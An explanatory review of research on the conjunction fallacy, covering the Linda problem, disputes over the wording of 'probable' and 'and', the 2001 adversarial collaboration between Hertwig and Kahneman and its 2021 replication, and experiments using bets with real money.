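# How the conjunction fallacy holds up under betting, payment, group discussion and adversarial collaboration

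## The Linda problem and how its error rate is measured

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Its best-known demonstration is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most of the students who first answered it got it wrong, and psychologists, philosophers and economists have argued ever since about whether the mistake comes from people's reasoning or from the question.

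The answer counts as wrong because it breaks the conjunction rule, under which the probability that A and B are both true cannot exceed the probability that A is true. If 100 women fit the same description and 5 of them are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers, even if 95 of the 100 are feminists. In symbols, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term is never negative. The rule holds whether or not A and B are related.

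### The 1983 results

Linda, in the description, is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman gave this sketch to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia and asked them to choose the more probable of two statements. The first was "Linda is a bank teller", and the second was the same sentence with the words "and is active in the feminist movement" added.

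*On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) reports that 121 of 142 students (85%) chose the second statement. Reversing the order of the statements made no difference.

This was a late and deliberately blunt version of the test. In an earlier one, people ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least probable. Five were fillers, such as "Linda is a psychiatric social worker", which hid the comparison that mattered. Among students with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in the subject. Training did help when the comparison was obvious. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements on a nine-point scale, 36% broke the rule.

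All of these are within-subjects designs, in which each person judges both statements. Tversky and Kahneman also ran the ranking task between subjects. One group ranked the feminist bank teller among the five filler items, and another ranked the bank teller among the same five. For students without statistical training, the average ranks were 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is most probable. Students who saw both statements in one list gave the same averages. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both to notice the repetition and correct themselves, but there was no sign of this in the ranks.

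### The representativeness account

Their explanation was that people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. The sketch of Linda suggests an activist, so she seems more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller. People therefore judge the more detailed statement to be more probable, even though the added detail shrinks the set of women who could satisfy it.

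To check this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 other students to rank the same statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Of these students, 85% ranked feminist above feminist bank teller, and feminist bank teller above bank teller. The average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at .98, though a correlation between group averages reveals little about how any one person thinks. Another result also suggests that people judged probability by resemblance. When the sketch was left out and Linda was described only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

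Resemblance probably doesn't fully explain the error. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, point to experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that paired statements about two different people, for example that Linda is a feminist and that a man called Bill plays jazz. The errors were just as common, even though there was no single person whose resemblance to the combined statement could be judged. Tentori (2020), in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, reports the complaint that representativeness is too vague to predict when the error will occur. She proposes a more precise predictor, which is how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. In one of her experiments, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose whether it was most probable that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is a mountaineer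 who gives music lessons, or that O. is a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so adding that detail barely lowers the probability. But 83% of the people who answered wrongly chose the music lessons, which the violin degree supports.

### Objections to the Linda problem

Critics have mostly disputed whether people made a mistake at all, rather than why they made it. According to *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002), an answer is a mistake only if the person understands "probability" in its technical sense and takes the single statement to mean the same thing on its own as it does inside the conjunction.

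In everyday speech "probable" can also mean plausible, credible or well supported by the evidence. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that the Linda problem leads people towards these other senses. The conjunction rule can be applied without reading the sketch, but people expect what they are told in conversation to be relevant, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of the sketch. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich rank the statements and then paraphrase the word "probability" for an imaginary person who did not know it. Fifteen students broke the rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical paraphrase. Of the 39 paraphrases from all the students, only 7 were mathematical.

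The sample is small, and the students explained the word only after they had answered. The most common paraphrase, "possibility", also does not obviously excuse the answer, because if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could be a bank teller. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Students in Salzburg rated how typical Linda was of each group before judging probability, which was meant to make them take "probable" as asking about something other than fit. Of these students, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who judged probability alone. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the figures were 27% and 82%. This result is also compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's account, in which people confuse typicality with probability, since judging both in turn may help people separate them. To avoid the word "probable", Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement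 people would bet on, and a majority still chose the conjunction, though a smaller one.

The word "and" is also ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is either. If "and" means "or" in this way, the longer description covers more people and there is no error. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) make this argument in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* about frequency formats, which ask how many of 100 such women fit a description. The ambiguity cannot explain the 85%, because, as they grant in a footnote, it did not arise in the original wording about one Linda.

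A more serious worry is that, next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", a plain "bank teller" may suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading the students could be right, because most bank tellers who fit Linda's description may well be feminists. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent this reading in two ways. First, they had 119 students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, where it makes sense to judge each one separately, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Then they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was also a feminist. Of 75 students, 57% rated the conjunction higher and 16% rated it lower. The remaining 27% must have rated the two equally, which the conjunction rule permits. The misreading may therefore account for some of the original errors, but most students still made the error with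 the clearer wording.

The best evidence on this point in the 1983 paper comes from doctors. Internists read short case histories and ranked symptoms by how likely the patient was to have them. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the options included partial paralysis, which is rare in such cases, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such cases, the doctors ranked the combination as more likely than the rare symptom in an average of 91% of direct comparisons. Tversky and Kahneman then asked 62 of them whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others, and 60 said one among others.

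Later experimenters added "A and not B" as a third option, so that people would have no reason to read plain "A" that way. Hertwig and colleagues discuss one such question, which asked which group is largest among 100 Scandinavians: people with blond hair, people with blond hair and blue eyes, or people with blond hair and without blue eyes. The blond and blue-eyed group drew 46% of the answers. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, conclude that no control for misreading has eliminated the effect. Both are parties to the dispute, but Tentori also concedes in a chapter that the original rates were "somewhat inflated".

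Two further objections concern the conditions of the test, not its wording. The students in the 1983 test had nothing to gain from a correct answer, and they answered alone. Charness and colleagues, who are economists, observe that people seldom make important decisions this way, since they can usually discuss them first and have a reason to get them right. They conclude that the error matters little outside the laboratory, a view that is compatible with every result above.

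### Why error rates from different studies do not compare directly

Experiments that test these objections usually report an error rate below 85%, which encourages readers to subtract one rate from the other. The difference is meaningful only if both studies used the same question format and counted errors in the same way.

The simplest way to misread an error rate is to ignore guessing. Someone who picks between two statements at random errs half the time, so a group that has no idea would have an error rate of about 50%. An error rate of 85% could mean that 85% of people were drawn to the conjunction and 15% knew the rule, or that 70% were drawn to it and 30% guessed. Lower error rates are harder to interpret. The 58% that Charness and colleagues found among unpaid individuals in 2010 could mean that 58% were drawn to the conjunction and the rest knew the rule, that 16% were drawn to it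 and the rest guessed, or something in between.

The error rate expected from random answers also depends on the form of the answer. The table shows this rate for four tasks, along with the observed result for each.

| Task | What counts as an error | Errors from random answers | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two statements | Choosing the conjunction | 50% | 85% |
| Rank eight statements | Conjunction above "bank teller" | 50% | 89% |
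| Rate both statements from 1 to 9 | Higher rating for the conjunction | 44% | 82% |
| Choose one of three groups (Scandinavians) | Choosing "blond hair and blue eyes" | 33% | 46% |

The error rate also depends on the form of the answer. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite a review that found a median error rate of 87% across 17 conditions in which people ranked the Linda statements by probability. They report that asking for numerical estimates instead lowers the rate by about 30 percentage points, and they attribute the drop to people applying a rule for combining numbers when they estimate. Unlike rankings, estimates also allow ties.

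An error rate of 50% also matters because it is the most that simple random noise can produce. Costello and Watts consider people who reason correctly but whose estimates vary at random. If their estimate for "A and B" is on average no higher than their estimate for "A", the noise will make it higher at most half the time. Simple noise therefore cannot produce an error rate of 85%, and Costello and Watts had to extend their model to reach rates that high.

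The error rate also depends on the choice of events. The fallacy is most common when one part of the conjunction is improbable and the other probable, as with Linda. Costello and Watts cite a study in which the rate ranged from about 10%, for pairs of improbable events, to 85%. Tversky and Kahneman said that they had designed their problems to elicit errors and that the results were not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. A new study using problems less likely to elicit the error may therefore find a lower rate without refuting their findings.

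When a study asks each person several questions, "error rate" can mean the share of answers that break the rule or the share of people who break it at least once. If everyone has a 30% chance of erring on each of nine items, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all nine right is 0.7 to the ninth power, or about 4%, so about 96% of people will err at least once. The same results could then be reported as "30% of answers were wrong" or "96% of people committed the fallacy". If the same 30% of people erred on every item and the rest never did, both figures would be 30%. Other studies give each person a score instead. In one that PsyPost reported in *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction* (2021), 500 people each chose between two statements in 18 scenarios, and the score was their number of errors. Random guessing would give an average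 of nine.

A between-subjects design cannot measure an individual error rate, because no one compares the two statements. As Hertwig and colleagues note, someone who judges only the feminist bank teller has made no mistake. Such a study can find only a conjunction effect, which is a higher average estimate for "A and B" in one group than for "A" in another. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, for instance, divided 1,032 people among four conditions in a preregistered replication. Their design can establish an effect, but not how many people would have broken the rule with both statements in front of them. A few people can also create an effect by themselves. Suppose everyone in one group guesses that 5 of 100 women are bank tellers, while in the other group 90% of people guess 4 feminist bank tellers and 10% guess 50. The second group's average is 8.6, although 90% of its members guessed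 lower than anyone in the first.

Tversky and Kahneman nevertheless thought the between-subjects test might be more realistic. A doctor or judge usually considers one possibility without seeing a broader one beside it, and so rarely makes the comparison that would expose the error.

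## The 2001 adversarial collaboration and its 2021 replication

Whether people see one statement or both matters especially in frequency formats, where they estimate how many people fit a description. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that people who judged both statements broke the conjunction rule much less often in this format. Critics concluded that the wording of the original question had caused much of the error. Two of the opponents, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, tested this in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the dispute and the three resulting experiments.

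### The dispute over frequency formats

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that frequency formats can reduce or even eliminate errors of judgement. In a study by Hertwig and Gigerenzer, people estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. Nobody broke the conjunction rule by giving a higher number for the second group than for the first.

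The two sides explained this differently. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" leaves less room than "probable" for non-mathematical meanings. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting people helps them notice that one group contains the other. If so, the benefit should disappear when each person sees only one of the two groups.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, argued that frequency judgements are also open to large, systematic biases. They had described 1,000 women like Linda to three groups of students. The first group estimated the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", and 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. The second group estimated only the bank tellers and the third only the conjunction, each alongside a filler item, high school teachers. The third group's average estimate for the conjunction was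 significantly higher than the second group's for bank tellers, a conjunction effect. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never simply claimed that frequency formats make all such errors disappear, and that his models predict when frequency judgements are valid.

Even the within-subjects result is less clear than it looks, because the early comparisons changed several things at once. The frequency question mentioned 100 or 200 women and asked for a number, while the probability question mentioned one woman and asked for a ranking. Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, mentioned 100 women in every version. In their first experiment, 57% of students broke the rule when they estimated frequencies, 56% when they estimated probabilities and 88% when they ranked probabilities. In their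 second, the frequency version had blanks to fill in ("__ out of __"), and the figures, in the same order, were 33%, 71% and 82%. So students did better with frequencies than with numerical probabilities in only one of the two experiments. Ranking also produced more errors than estimation when both questions were about frequencies. In an earlier study by Hertwig, cited by Hertwig and colleagues, 21 of 25 people broke the rule when they ranked groups by frequency, but only 3 of 23 did when they estimated the frequencies.

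Hertwig objected to the word "and" in the 1996 experiment. The phrase "bank tellers and active feminists", like "friends and colleagues", joins two plural nouns and could mean everyone who is either. He ran an unpublished study at the University of Munich with 30 students in each group. Out of 1,000 women, the average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". When the question instead asked about bank tellers "who are active in the feminist movement", the average was only 125. The conjunction effect appeared only with the "and" wording. About 30% of the students who judged that wording asked, without prompting, whether it meant both or either.

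The answers varied so widely that the Munich data are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 75 women per 1,000 between "who are" and plain "bank tellers". Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous, but doubted that his own participants had taken it to mean "or". He also thought that "who are" is practically an instruction to narrow down the group of bank tellers, so he too expected it to produce no effect.

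Hertwig then proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which follows the 1983 wording more closely and is hard to read as meaning "either". He predicted that this phrase would produce no conjunction effect, but Kahneman predicted that it would. Kahneman added a phrase without a connecting word, "feminist bank tellers", and expected an effect there too.

### Three experiments with an arbiter

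Mellers collected the data. In all three experiments, students read the sketch of Linda and answered the question "Of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?" Each student answered it for one target phrase, so every comparison was between subjects. They did the same for a man called James.

In the first experiment, each student at Ohio State University also estimated one filler item, again high school teachers. About 108 students judged each phrase. "And are" produced as large an effect as "and", as Kahneman had predicted, and estimates were also higher for "feminist bank tellers" (32.3) than for "bank tellers" (24.6). "Bank tellers who are feminists" averaged 34.6, although neither man had expected an effect with "who are". "Feminists who are bank tellers" averaged 27.6, which was not significantly above "bank tellers". The two "who are" phrases describe the same women, so the students were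 probably not just estimating the size of a group.

The two sides had agreed that each could propose one more experiment. Hertwig's had no filler items and tested each phrase on about 96 Ohio State students, who were paid $1 each. The conjunction effect remained with "and" but disappeared with "and are" and "who are". The results for a third character, Bill, showed the same pattern.

Kahneman suspected that people analyse a phrase's wording when they see it on its own but go by resemblance when they must compare it with something else. So his experiment included five filler items, and students ranked all six groups from most to least frequent before estimating any of them. About 40 Berkeley students judged each phrase, and the effect returned with both "and" and "and are".

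| Experiment | Filler items | "Bank tellers" | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

*Average estimates for Linda, out of 100.*

Besides the difference in fillers, the third experiment used students from another university and had them rank the groups first, and ranking raises error rates in other studies. It is therefore unclear how much of the returning effect came from the fillers.

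The results for James were uneven. He grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts, so he seems likely to be an artist and unlikely to be a Republican. In the first experiment, no phrase produced a conjunction effect. In the second, the averages were 19.8 for "Republicans", 42.7 with "and" and 20.0 with "and are". In the third, both phrases produced an effect. The 42.7 is close to the 45.1 that students gave for artists alone, which would make sense if many of them had counted everyone who was either an artist or a Republican. This is probably the best support in the 2001 data for Hertwig's view of "and".

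### How Hertwig and Kahneman read the results

Both men agreed that filler items lead people to make comparisons and make conjunction effects more likely. In the first experiment, about two thirds of the students gave two estimates that added up to 100, as though every woman like Linda had to be either a teacher or whatever the target phrase described, although nothing in the instructions suggested this. Only a third of the students in Munich did this, which may be why "who are" produced an effect in Ohio but not in Munich.

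Hertwig argued that ambiguity explains the second experiment well and the other two less well. In his view, fillers can make an effect appear by changing the estimate for the single group. Between the second and third experiments, the average for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the average for "and are" barely changed. This explanation doesn't work for the first experiment, where the average for "bank tellers" was slightly higher than in the second and the average for "and are" was nearly twice as high.

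Kahneman considered the ambiguity hypothesis "conclusively rejected" by the first and third experiments, in which "and" and "and are" gave indistinguishable results. He wrote that the second experiment was a complete surprise. He suggested that people who judge a phrase in isolation think more deliberately and so notice that "and are" is restrictive. This explanation is close to Hertwig's position, because it implies that "and" restricts the group less clearly. Kahneman admitted that he formed the explanation after seeing the results, and he proposed ways to test it. For example, distracting people should bring back the effect with "and are", and having them read the phrases aloud should weaken the effect.

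Neither Hertwig nor Kahneman gave up his general position, but both made concessions in their joint conclusion. Hertwig acknowledged that the ambiguity of "and" is only one cause of conjunction effects in frequency formats. Kahneman acknowledged that people override the representativeness heuristic under some conditions, and that there may be others to find.

Mellers and colleagues also published a protocol for other scientists who want to work this way, adapted in light of what had gone wrong in their own case. Its main rules are:

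- Before the first study, the opponents say which results would change their minds, and the arbiter records their predictions.
- They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may add one experiment.
- Everyone is an author of the article. If they still disagree, the opponents write separate discussions of an agreed length.
- The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

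Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman had presented adversarial collaboration as a new method. Edwin Locke then told them that he had worked in the same way with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, on a dispute about whether people should take part in setting their own goals. That study had appeared in 1988. Mellers and her colleagues credited it and apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

### The 2021 replication

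Only the second experiment favoured Hertwig on "and are". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated its main design on a larger scale in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They recruited 1,032 people in the United States through Amazon's online work platform and preregistered the study, recording their plans before they collected the data. They left out filler items because both sides had agreed that fillers encourage comparison. Each person judged one phrase about Linda and the matching phrase about James.

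For Linda, the averages were 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 with "and" and 19.6 with "and are". Both conjunctions averaged about half a standard deviation higher than "bank tellers" (Cohen's d of 0.49 and 0.50). In an equivalence test, Chandrashekar and colleagues ruled out a difference of 0.22 standard deviations or more between "and" and "and are", and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by more than ten to one. The "and are" effect that had disappeared in 2001 was therefore present for Linda, even without fillers. This counts against both Hertwig's explanation and Kahneman's suggestion that people who see a phrase in isolation notice the restriction.

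The average for "and are" was almost the same in both studies, at 21.8 in 2001 and 19.6 in 2021, but the average for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 9.9. The 2001 students may have overestimated the number of bank tellers, which would have hidden an effect.

The James sketch produced no conjunction effect. The average estimates were 18.4 for "Republicans", 15.2 for the conjunction worded with "and", and 15.6 for the one worded with "and are". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the sketch fits an artist less well than Linda's fits a feminist. Participants estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda are feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James are artists. They also thought Republicans were more common among people like James than bank tellers among people like Linda. A contrast between a probable and an improbable part favours the effect, and James's sketch had less of it, so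 it was a weaker test.

Mellers and colleagues had suggested something similar about their own first experiment, and the idea fits the rest of the data well. The table lists all eight comparisons from the two papers, ordered by the gap between the averages for the likely group (feminists or artists) and the unlikely group (bank tellers or Republicans).

| Story and study | Filler items | Gap, out of 100 | Effect with "and" | Effect with "and are" |
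|---|---|---|---|---|
| James, 2001, first | One | 12 | No | No |
| James, 2021 | None | 18 | No | No |
| James, 2001, second | None | 25 | Yes | No |
| Linda, 2001, second | None | 26 | Yes | No |
| Linda, 2001, first | One | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Linda, 2001, third | Five | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| James, 2001, third | Five | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Linda, 2021 | None | 49 | Yes | Yes |

There was no effect when the gap was below 20. Only "and" produced an effect when the gap was about 25, and both phrases did when it was larger. This pattern suggests that fillers matter mainly because they change the gap, but the evidence is weak. There are only eight comparisons, nobody predicted the pattern, and the average for the unlikely group is used to calculate both the gap and the effect, so an average that is low by chance makes both larger.

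### How people read "and"

None of these experiments asked people what they thought "and" meant. In 2001 Kahneman had suggested having participants mark their interpretation on a Venn diagram, and Hertwig and colleagues did this with 119 people in Berlin. Each person estimated how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to one group, then shaded the matching area of two overlapping circles. Of the 59 people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 (24%) shaded both circles entirely, which means they had read "and" as "or". These 14 gave an average estimate of 59 women. The other 45 averaged 10, not significantly more than the 7 that a separate group gave for "bank tellers", so the effect came from the minority who read "and" as "or".

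A similar minority could explain the second experiment of 2001. If 23% of those students had read "and" as "or" and answered 59, while the rest answered 21.8 as they did for "and are", the average would have been 30.4, the observed figure. But the same calculation predicts a gap between "and" and "and are" in 2021, and there was none. The Berlin result is also weakened because people shaded the diagram after giving a number, and a high number may have led some to shade a larger area.

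"And" can also suggest a cause. Hertwig and colleagues asked 80 students which was more probable: that smoking among German adolescents would fall by at least 15%, or that the tobacco tax would rise by 5 cents per cigarette and smoking would fall by that much. 64 students (80%) chose the second option, which breaks the conjunction rule. Of these, 35 then said that "and then", "and therefore" or "is the cause for" best matched their understanding of the sentence. In another experiment, one group of students put the probability of both the tax rise and the fall in smoking at 26%, and another group put the probability of the fall, assuming the tax rise, at 27%. Hertwig and colleagues infer that many people asked for the first probability estimate the second instead. A fall in smoking may well be more probable given a tax rise than overall, so these people would have made no mistake about the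 question they had in mind.

Yet their data also contain strong evidence of real error. Of the 80 students, 43 said that plain "and" best matched their understanding, and 29 of those 43 (67%) still chose the conjunction. Hertwig and colleagues accept that some people may make this error, but conclude that earlier studies overestimated how many do.

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) had already rejected the causal defence in *The conjunction fallacy: A misunderstanding about conjunction?*, writing that judging the effect on the assumption of the cause "merely indicates the reasoner's path to fallacy". The disagreement is about whether people misread the sentence or understood it and then judged it by the wrong probability. The matching estimates of 26% and 27% do not show which is right, because people would give the same number either way.

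Tentori and colleagues also wrote the question about which group of Scandinavians is largest. It includes "blond hair and not blue eyes" as a separate option, equivalent to "bank teller and not a feminist". This option was chosen by 15% of people, and "blond hair and blue eyes" by 46%, so 61% chose one of the two conjunctions. The total is slightly below the 67% expected from random choice, but guessing cannot explain why three times as many people chose one conjunction as the other. Tentori and colleagues also asked whether the conjunction implied the single statement, and most people understood that it did.

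Hertwig and colleagues replied that choosing the largest group amounts to ranking. They asked 76 German speakers to estimate the size of each group instead, and only 13 (17%) broke the conjunction rule at least once. The average estimates were still inconsistent in another way. On average, people estimated that 40 of 100 Scandinavians have blond hair and blue eyes and 30 have blond hair without blue eyes, which adds up to 70, but they estimated that only 56 have blond hair.

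The exchange continued in published replies. Tentori and Crupi ran two experiments using the Berlin group's own procedure for checking how people read "and", and reported that the results "overtly contradict" the earlier data and claims. Tentori's later review, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, cites a study in which training people to distinguish the meanings of "and" did not remove the error.

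Language may matter even when people read "and" correctly. In *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?*, Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and colleagues (2025) re-examined Tentori's problem about the violinist. The violin degree is evidence for the music lessons, but the lessons also fit the topic of the description, while owning an umbrella does not. In two experiments, they made the added detail relevant to the topic without changing its probability or how strongly the evidence supported it. More people then committed the conjunction fallacy, so relevance can raise the error rate by itself. Some of the effect that Tentori attributed to evidential support may therefore come from relevance.

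## Bets on real future events

Much of the dispute over wording concerns what people take "probable" to mean. An experimenter can avoid the word by asking which of two statements people would rather bet on. Suppose a bet on A and a bet on "A and B" offer the same prize. The bet on A pays whenever the bet on "A and B" does, and it also pays if A happens without B. Someone who prefers the bet on "A and B" is therefore making a mistake, whatever "probable" means.

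Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, and it requires no probability estimates. It still allows for innocent errors. Someone who is sure that A will not happen without B loses nothing by choosing either bet, but a forced choice may count their answer as an error. People can also misread "A" or "and", which experimenters have to address separately.

### How a description can support the conjunction

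A description can support a conjunction more than it supports one of the parts. A simple measure of support is the amount by which evidence e raises the probability of a hypothesis h:

support = P(h given e) − P(h)

Suppose that 2% of women of Linda's age are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, and that among women who fit Linda's description the figures are 1% and 0.8%. The description then lowers the probability of "bank teller" by 1 percentage point and raises that of "feminist bank teller" by 0.6 points. It is evidence against "bank teller" and for "feminist bank teller", yet the conjunction rule still holds, because 0.8% is less than 1%. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed other measures of evidential support, some of which *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* lists. All of them are positive when evidence raises a probability and negative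 when it lowers one, so in this example they are all negative for "bank teller" and positive for "feminist bank teller".

Someone who takes "more probable" to mean "better supported" would be right to choose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller", but wrong to bet that way. Across 1,000 women like Linda, a bet on "bank teller" would pay out ten times and a bet on "feminist bank teller" eight times. If this reading causes the errors, most of them should disappear when people bet.

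### The betting questions of 1983

Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10. The conjunction was chosen by 56% of them, compared with 85% of the students who were asked which statement was more probable. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a bet draws attention to the cases in which one option pays and the other does not, which helps some people see the dominance argument.

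They also used a game with real money. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students chose one of three sequences of green (G) and red (R). They would win $25 if their sequence came up consecutively anywhere in 20 rolls.

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G at the front, so RGRRR must appear whenever GRGRRR does. But GRGRRR has a larger share of greens, so it looks more like the result of rolling a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for money, 65% chose GRGRRR, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing. RGRRR has a 12.5% chance of appearing in 20 rolls, compared with 8.1% for GRGRRR, so the wrong choice cost a student about $1.10 on average.

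Sides and colleagues considered these questions inconclusive. *The conjunction fallacy under probability and betting instructions*, the Rice University thesis behind their article, objects that earlier experiments either involved no actual betting or had people bet on fictitious situations. The Linda question has both faults, because nobody could win the $10 and no fact could settle a bet about a person who does not exist.

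The die game has a different weakness, because neither option contains the word "and". In interviews, Tversky and Kahneman found that few students had noticed that one sequence contained the other. They then showed 88 other students a written version of the dominance argument beside an argument based on the proportion of greens, and 76% accepted the dominance argument. Many of the students who bet on GRGRRR had probably missed the connection between the sequences, which is a different error from seeing "A" next to "A and B" and preferring the second.

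Tversky and Kahneman had also asked about a real future event, though without a bet. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked possible outcomes of the 1981 final by likelihood, assuming he would reach it. Of these, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". Another 56 students marked which outcomes fitted each of several possible sequences of sets. With very few exceptions, they understood both statements as the conjunction rule requires.

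### Four experiments with real money

Sides and colleagues gave people booklets of paired statements about the near future. In one pair, the single statement was that the share of adolescents in Texas who smoke would fall by at least 15% by a certain date. The conjunction was that this would happen and Texas would also raise its cigarette tax by $1 a pack. Hertwig and colleagues later adapted this pair for their German question about tobacco tax.

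In the first three experiments, some people chose the statement they thought more probable, and others chose the one they would prefer to bet on, knowing that a bet might actually pay. According to the thesis, people were expected to commit the fallacy when judging probability but not when betting. The table gives the average number of errors per person on nine items, with errors as a share of answers in brackets.

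| Experiment | Probability instructions | Betting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rice University | 3.4 (38%) | 3.2 (36%) |
| Houston | 5.93 (66%) | 4.86 (54%) |
| Milan | 4.33 (48%) | 4.85 (54%) |
| *Expected from guessing* | *4.5 (50%)* | *4.5 (50%)* |

Betting did not come close to eliminating the fallacy, contrary to the thesis's prediction. Bettors made slightly fewer errors at Rice, about one fewer in Houston and slightly more in Milan. Sides and colleagues concluded that the fallacy was as frequent under betting instructions as under the usual ones. The Houston figures still allow for a modest benefit from betting.

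The bets also weaken the defence that people read "and" as suggesting a cause. Suppose someone takes the Texas conjunction to mean "smoking will fall if the tax goes up" and treats it as a bet that lapses if the tax stays the same. Bettors could win a prize but had no stake to get back, so a lapsed bet would pay nothing. The conditional bet would therefore pay only if the tax went up and smoking fell, exactly as a bet on the conjunction would, and the bet on smoking alone would still be at least as good.

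Bettors could still have taken "smoking will fall" to mean that it would fall without a tax rise. In the fourth experiment, bettors knew that the judge deciding whether their chosen sentence had come true would see only that sentence and have no reason to add "without a tax rise". Each person answered two items, and 28 of 43 people in one group (65%) and 25 of 40 in another (63%) erred at least once.

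### Guessing and small stakes

These figures show that betting did little to reduce the error, but they are weaker evidence that most people are drawn to the conjunction. In the first three experiments, only the Houston average under probability instructions is well above the 4.5 errors expected from guessing, and no group of bettors erred on much more than half of the items. In the fourth, a person who guessed on both items would err at least once 75% of the time, and both groups did slightly better than that. If errors on the two items were independent, about 40% of the answers were wrong.

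Sides and colleagues replied that random answers could not explain why error rates differed between items. Of 90 people, 51 erred on one item and only 19 on another. Items that produced many errors under one set of instructions tended to do so under the other. This is good evidence against the idea that everyone guessed. It also counts against a mixture in which some people always follow the rule and the rest always guess. In either case, the error rate would be about the same for every item.

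The reply establishes less about the size of the error. If all 90 people had guessed, about 45 would have erred, and chance could easily produce 51. Chance cannot explain the 19 errors, but those came from an item on which most people obeyed the rule. So the content of the statements clearly affected the choices, but it may have led people away from the conjunction on some items more than it drew them to it on others.

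The other difficulty is that the stakes were small. The prize was $50, but Sides and colleagues paid it on only one page of one person's booklet. With 15 people and 24 pages each, each page had a 1 in 360 chance of counting, so a choice was worth at most about 14 cents. An error cost even less. If a bettor thought that A had a 30% chance and "A and B" a 20% chance, choosing the conjunction would reduce the expected winnings by about 1.4 cents.

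A small prize may be enough to make the question clear, since "you win if this happens" means the same thing for one cent as for $50, but 1.4 cents gives people almost no reason to think hard. The 2002 experiments are therefore a fair test of whether people misunderstand "probable", but not of whether they are careless when little is at stake. The die game is more informative about carelessness, because real payoffs did not reduce the error there even though it cost about $1.10. Neither kind of bet rewards a correct answer as such, because the payoff depends on what happens, and a person can choose the better bet and lose or the worse one and win.

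### A reminder about "both"

In 2004 Bonini and Osherson, both from the 2002 team, returned to the subject with the psychologist Katya Tentori. Their paper, *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, tested a principle about money instead of probability, namely that a bet on "A and B" cannot be worth more than a bet on A at the same stakes. They designed the bets so that people would not read "A" as "A and not B", and printed a reminder with each conjunction that "both events must happen" for the bettor to win.

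People still often violated the principle. Bonini and his co-authors took this as evidence against the idea that most people spontaneously apply the logic of conjunction when they assess chances. Misreading "and" as "or" is unlikely to explain the result, because the reminder beside the bet corrected that reading.

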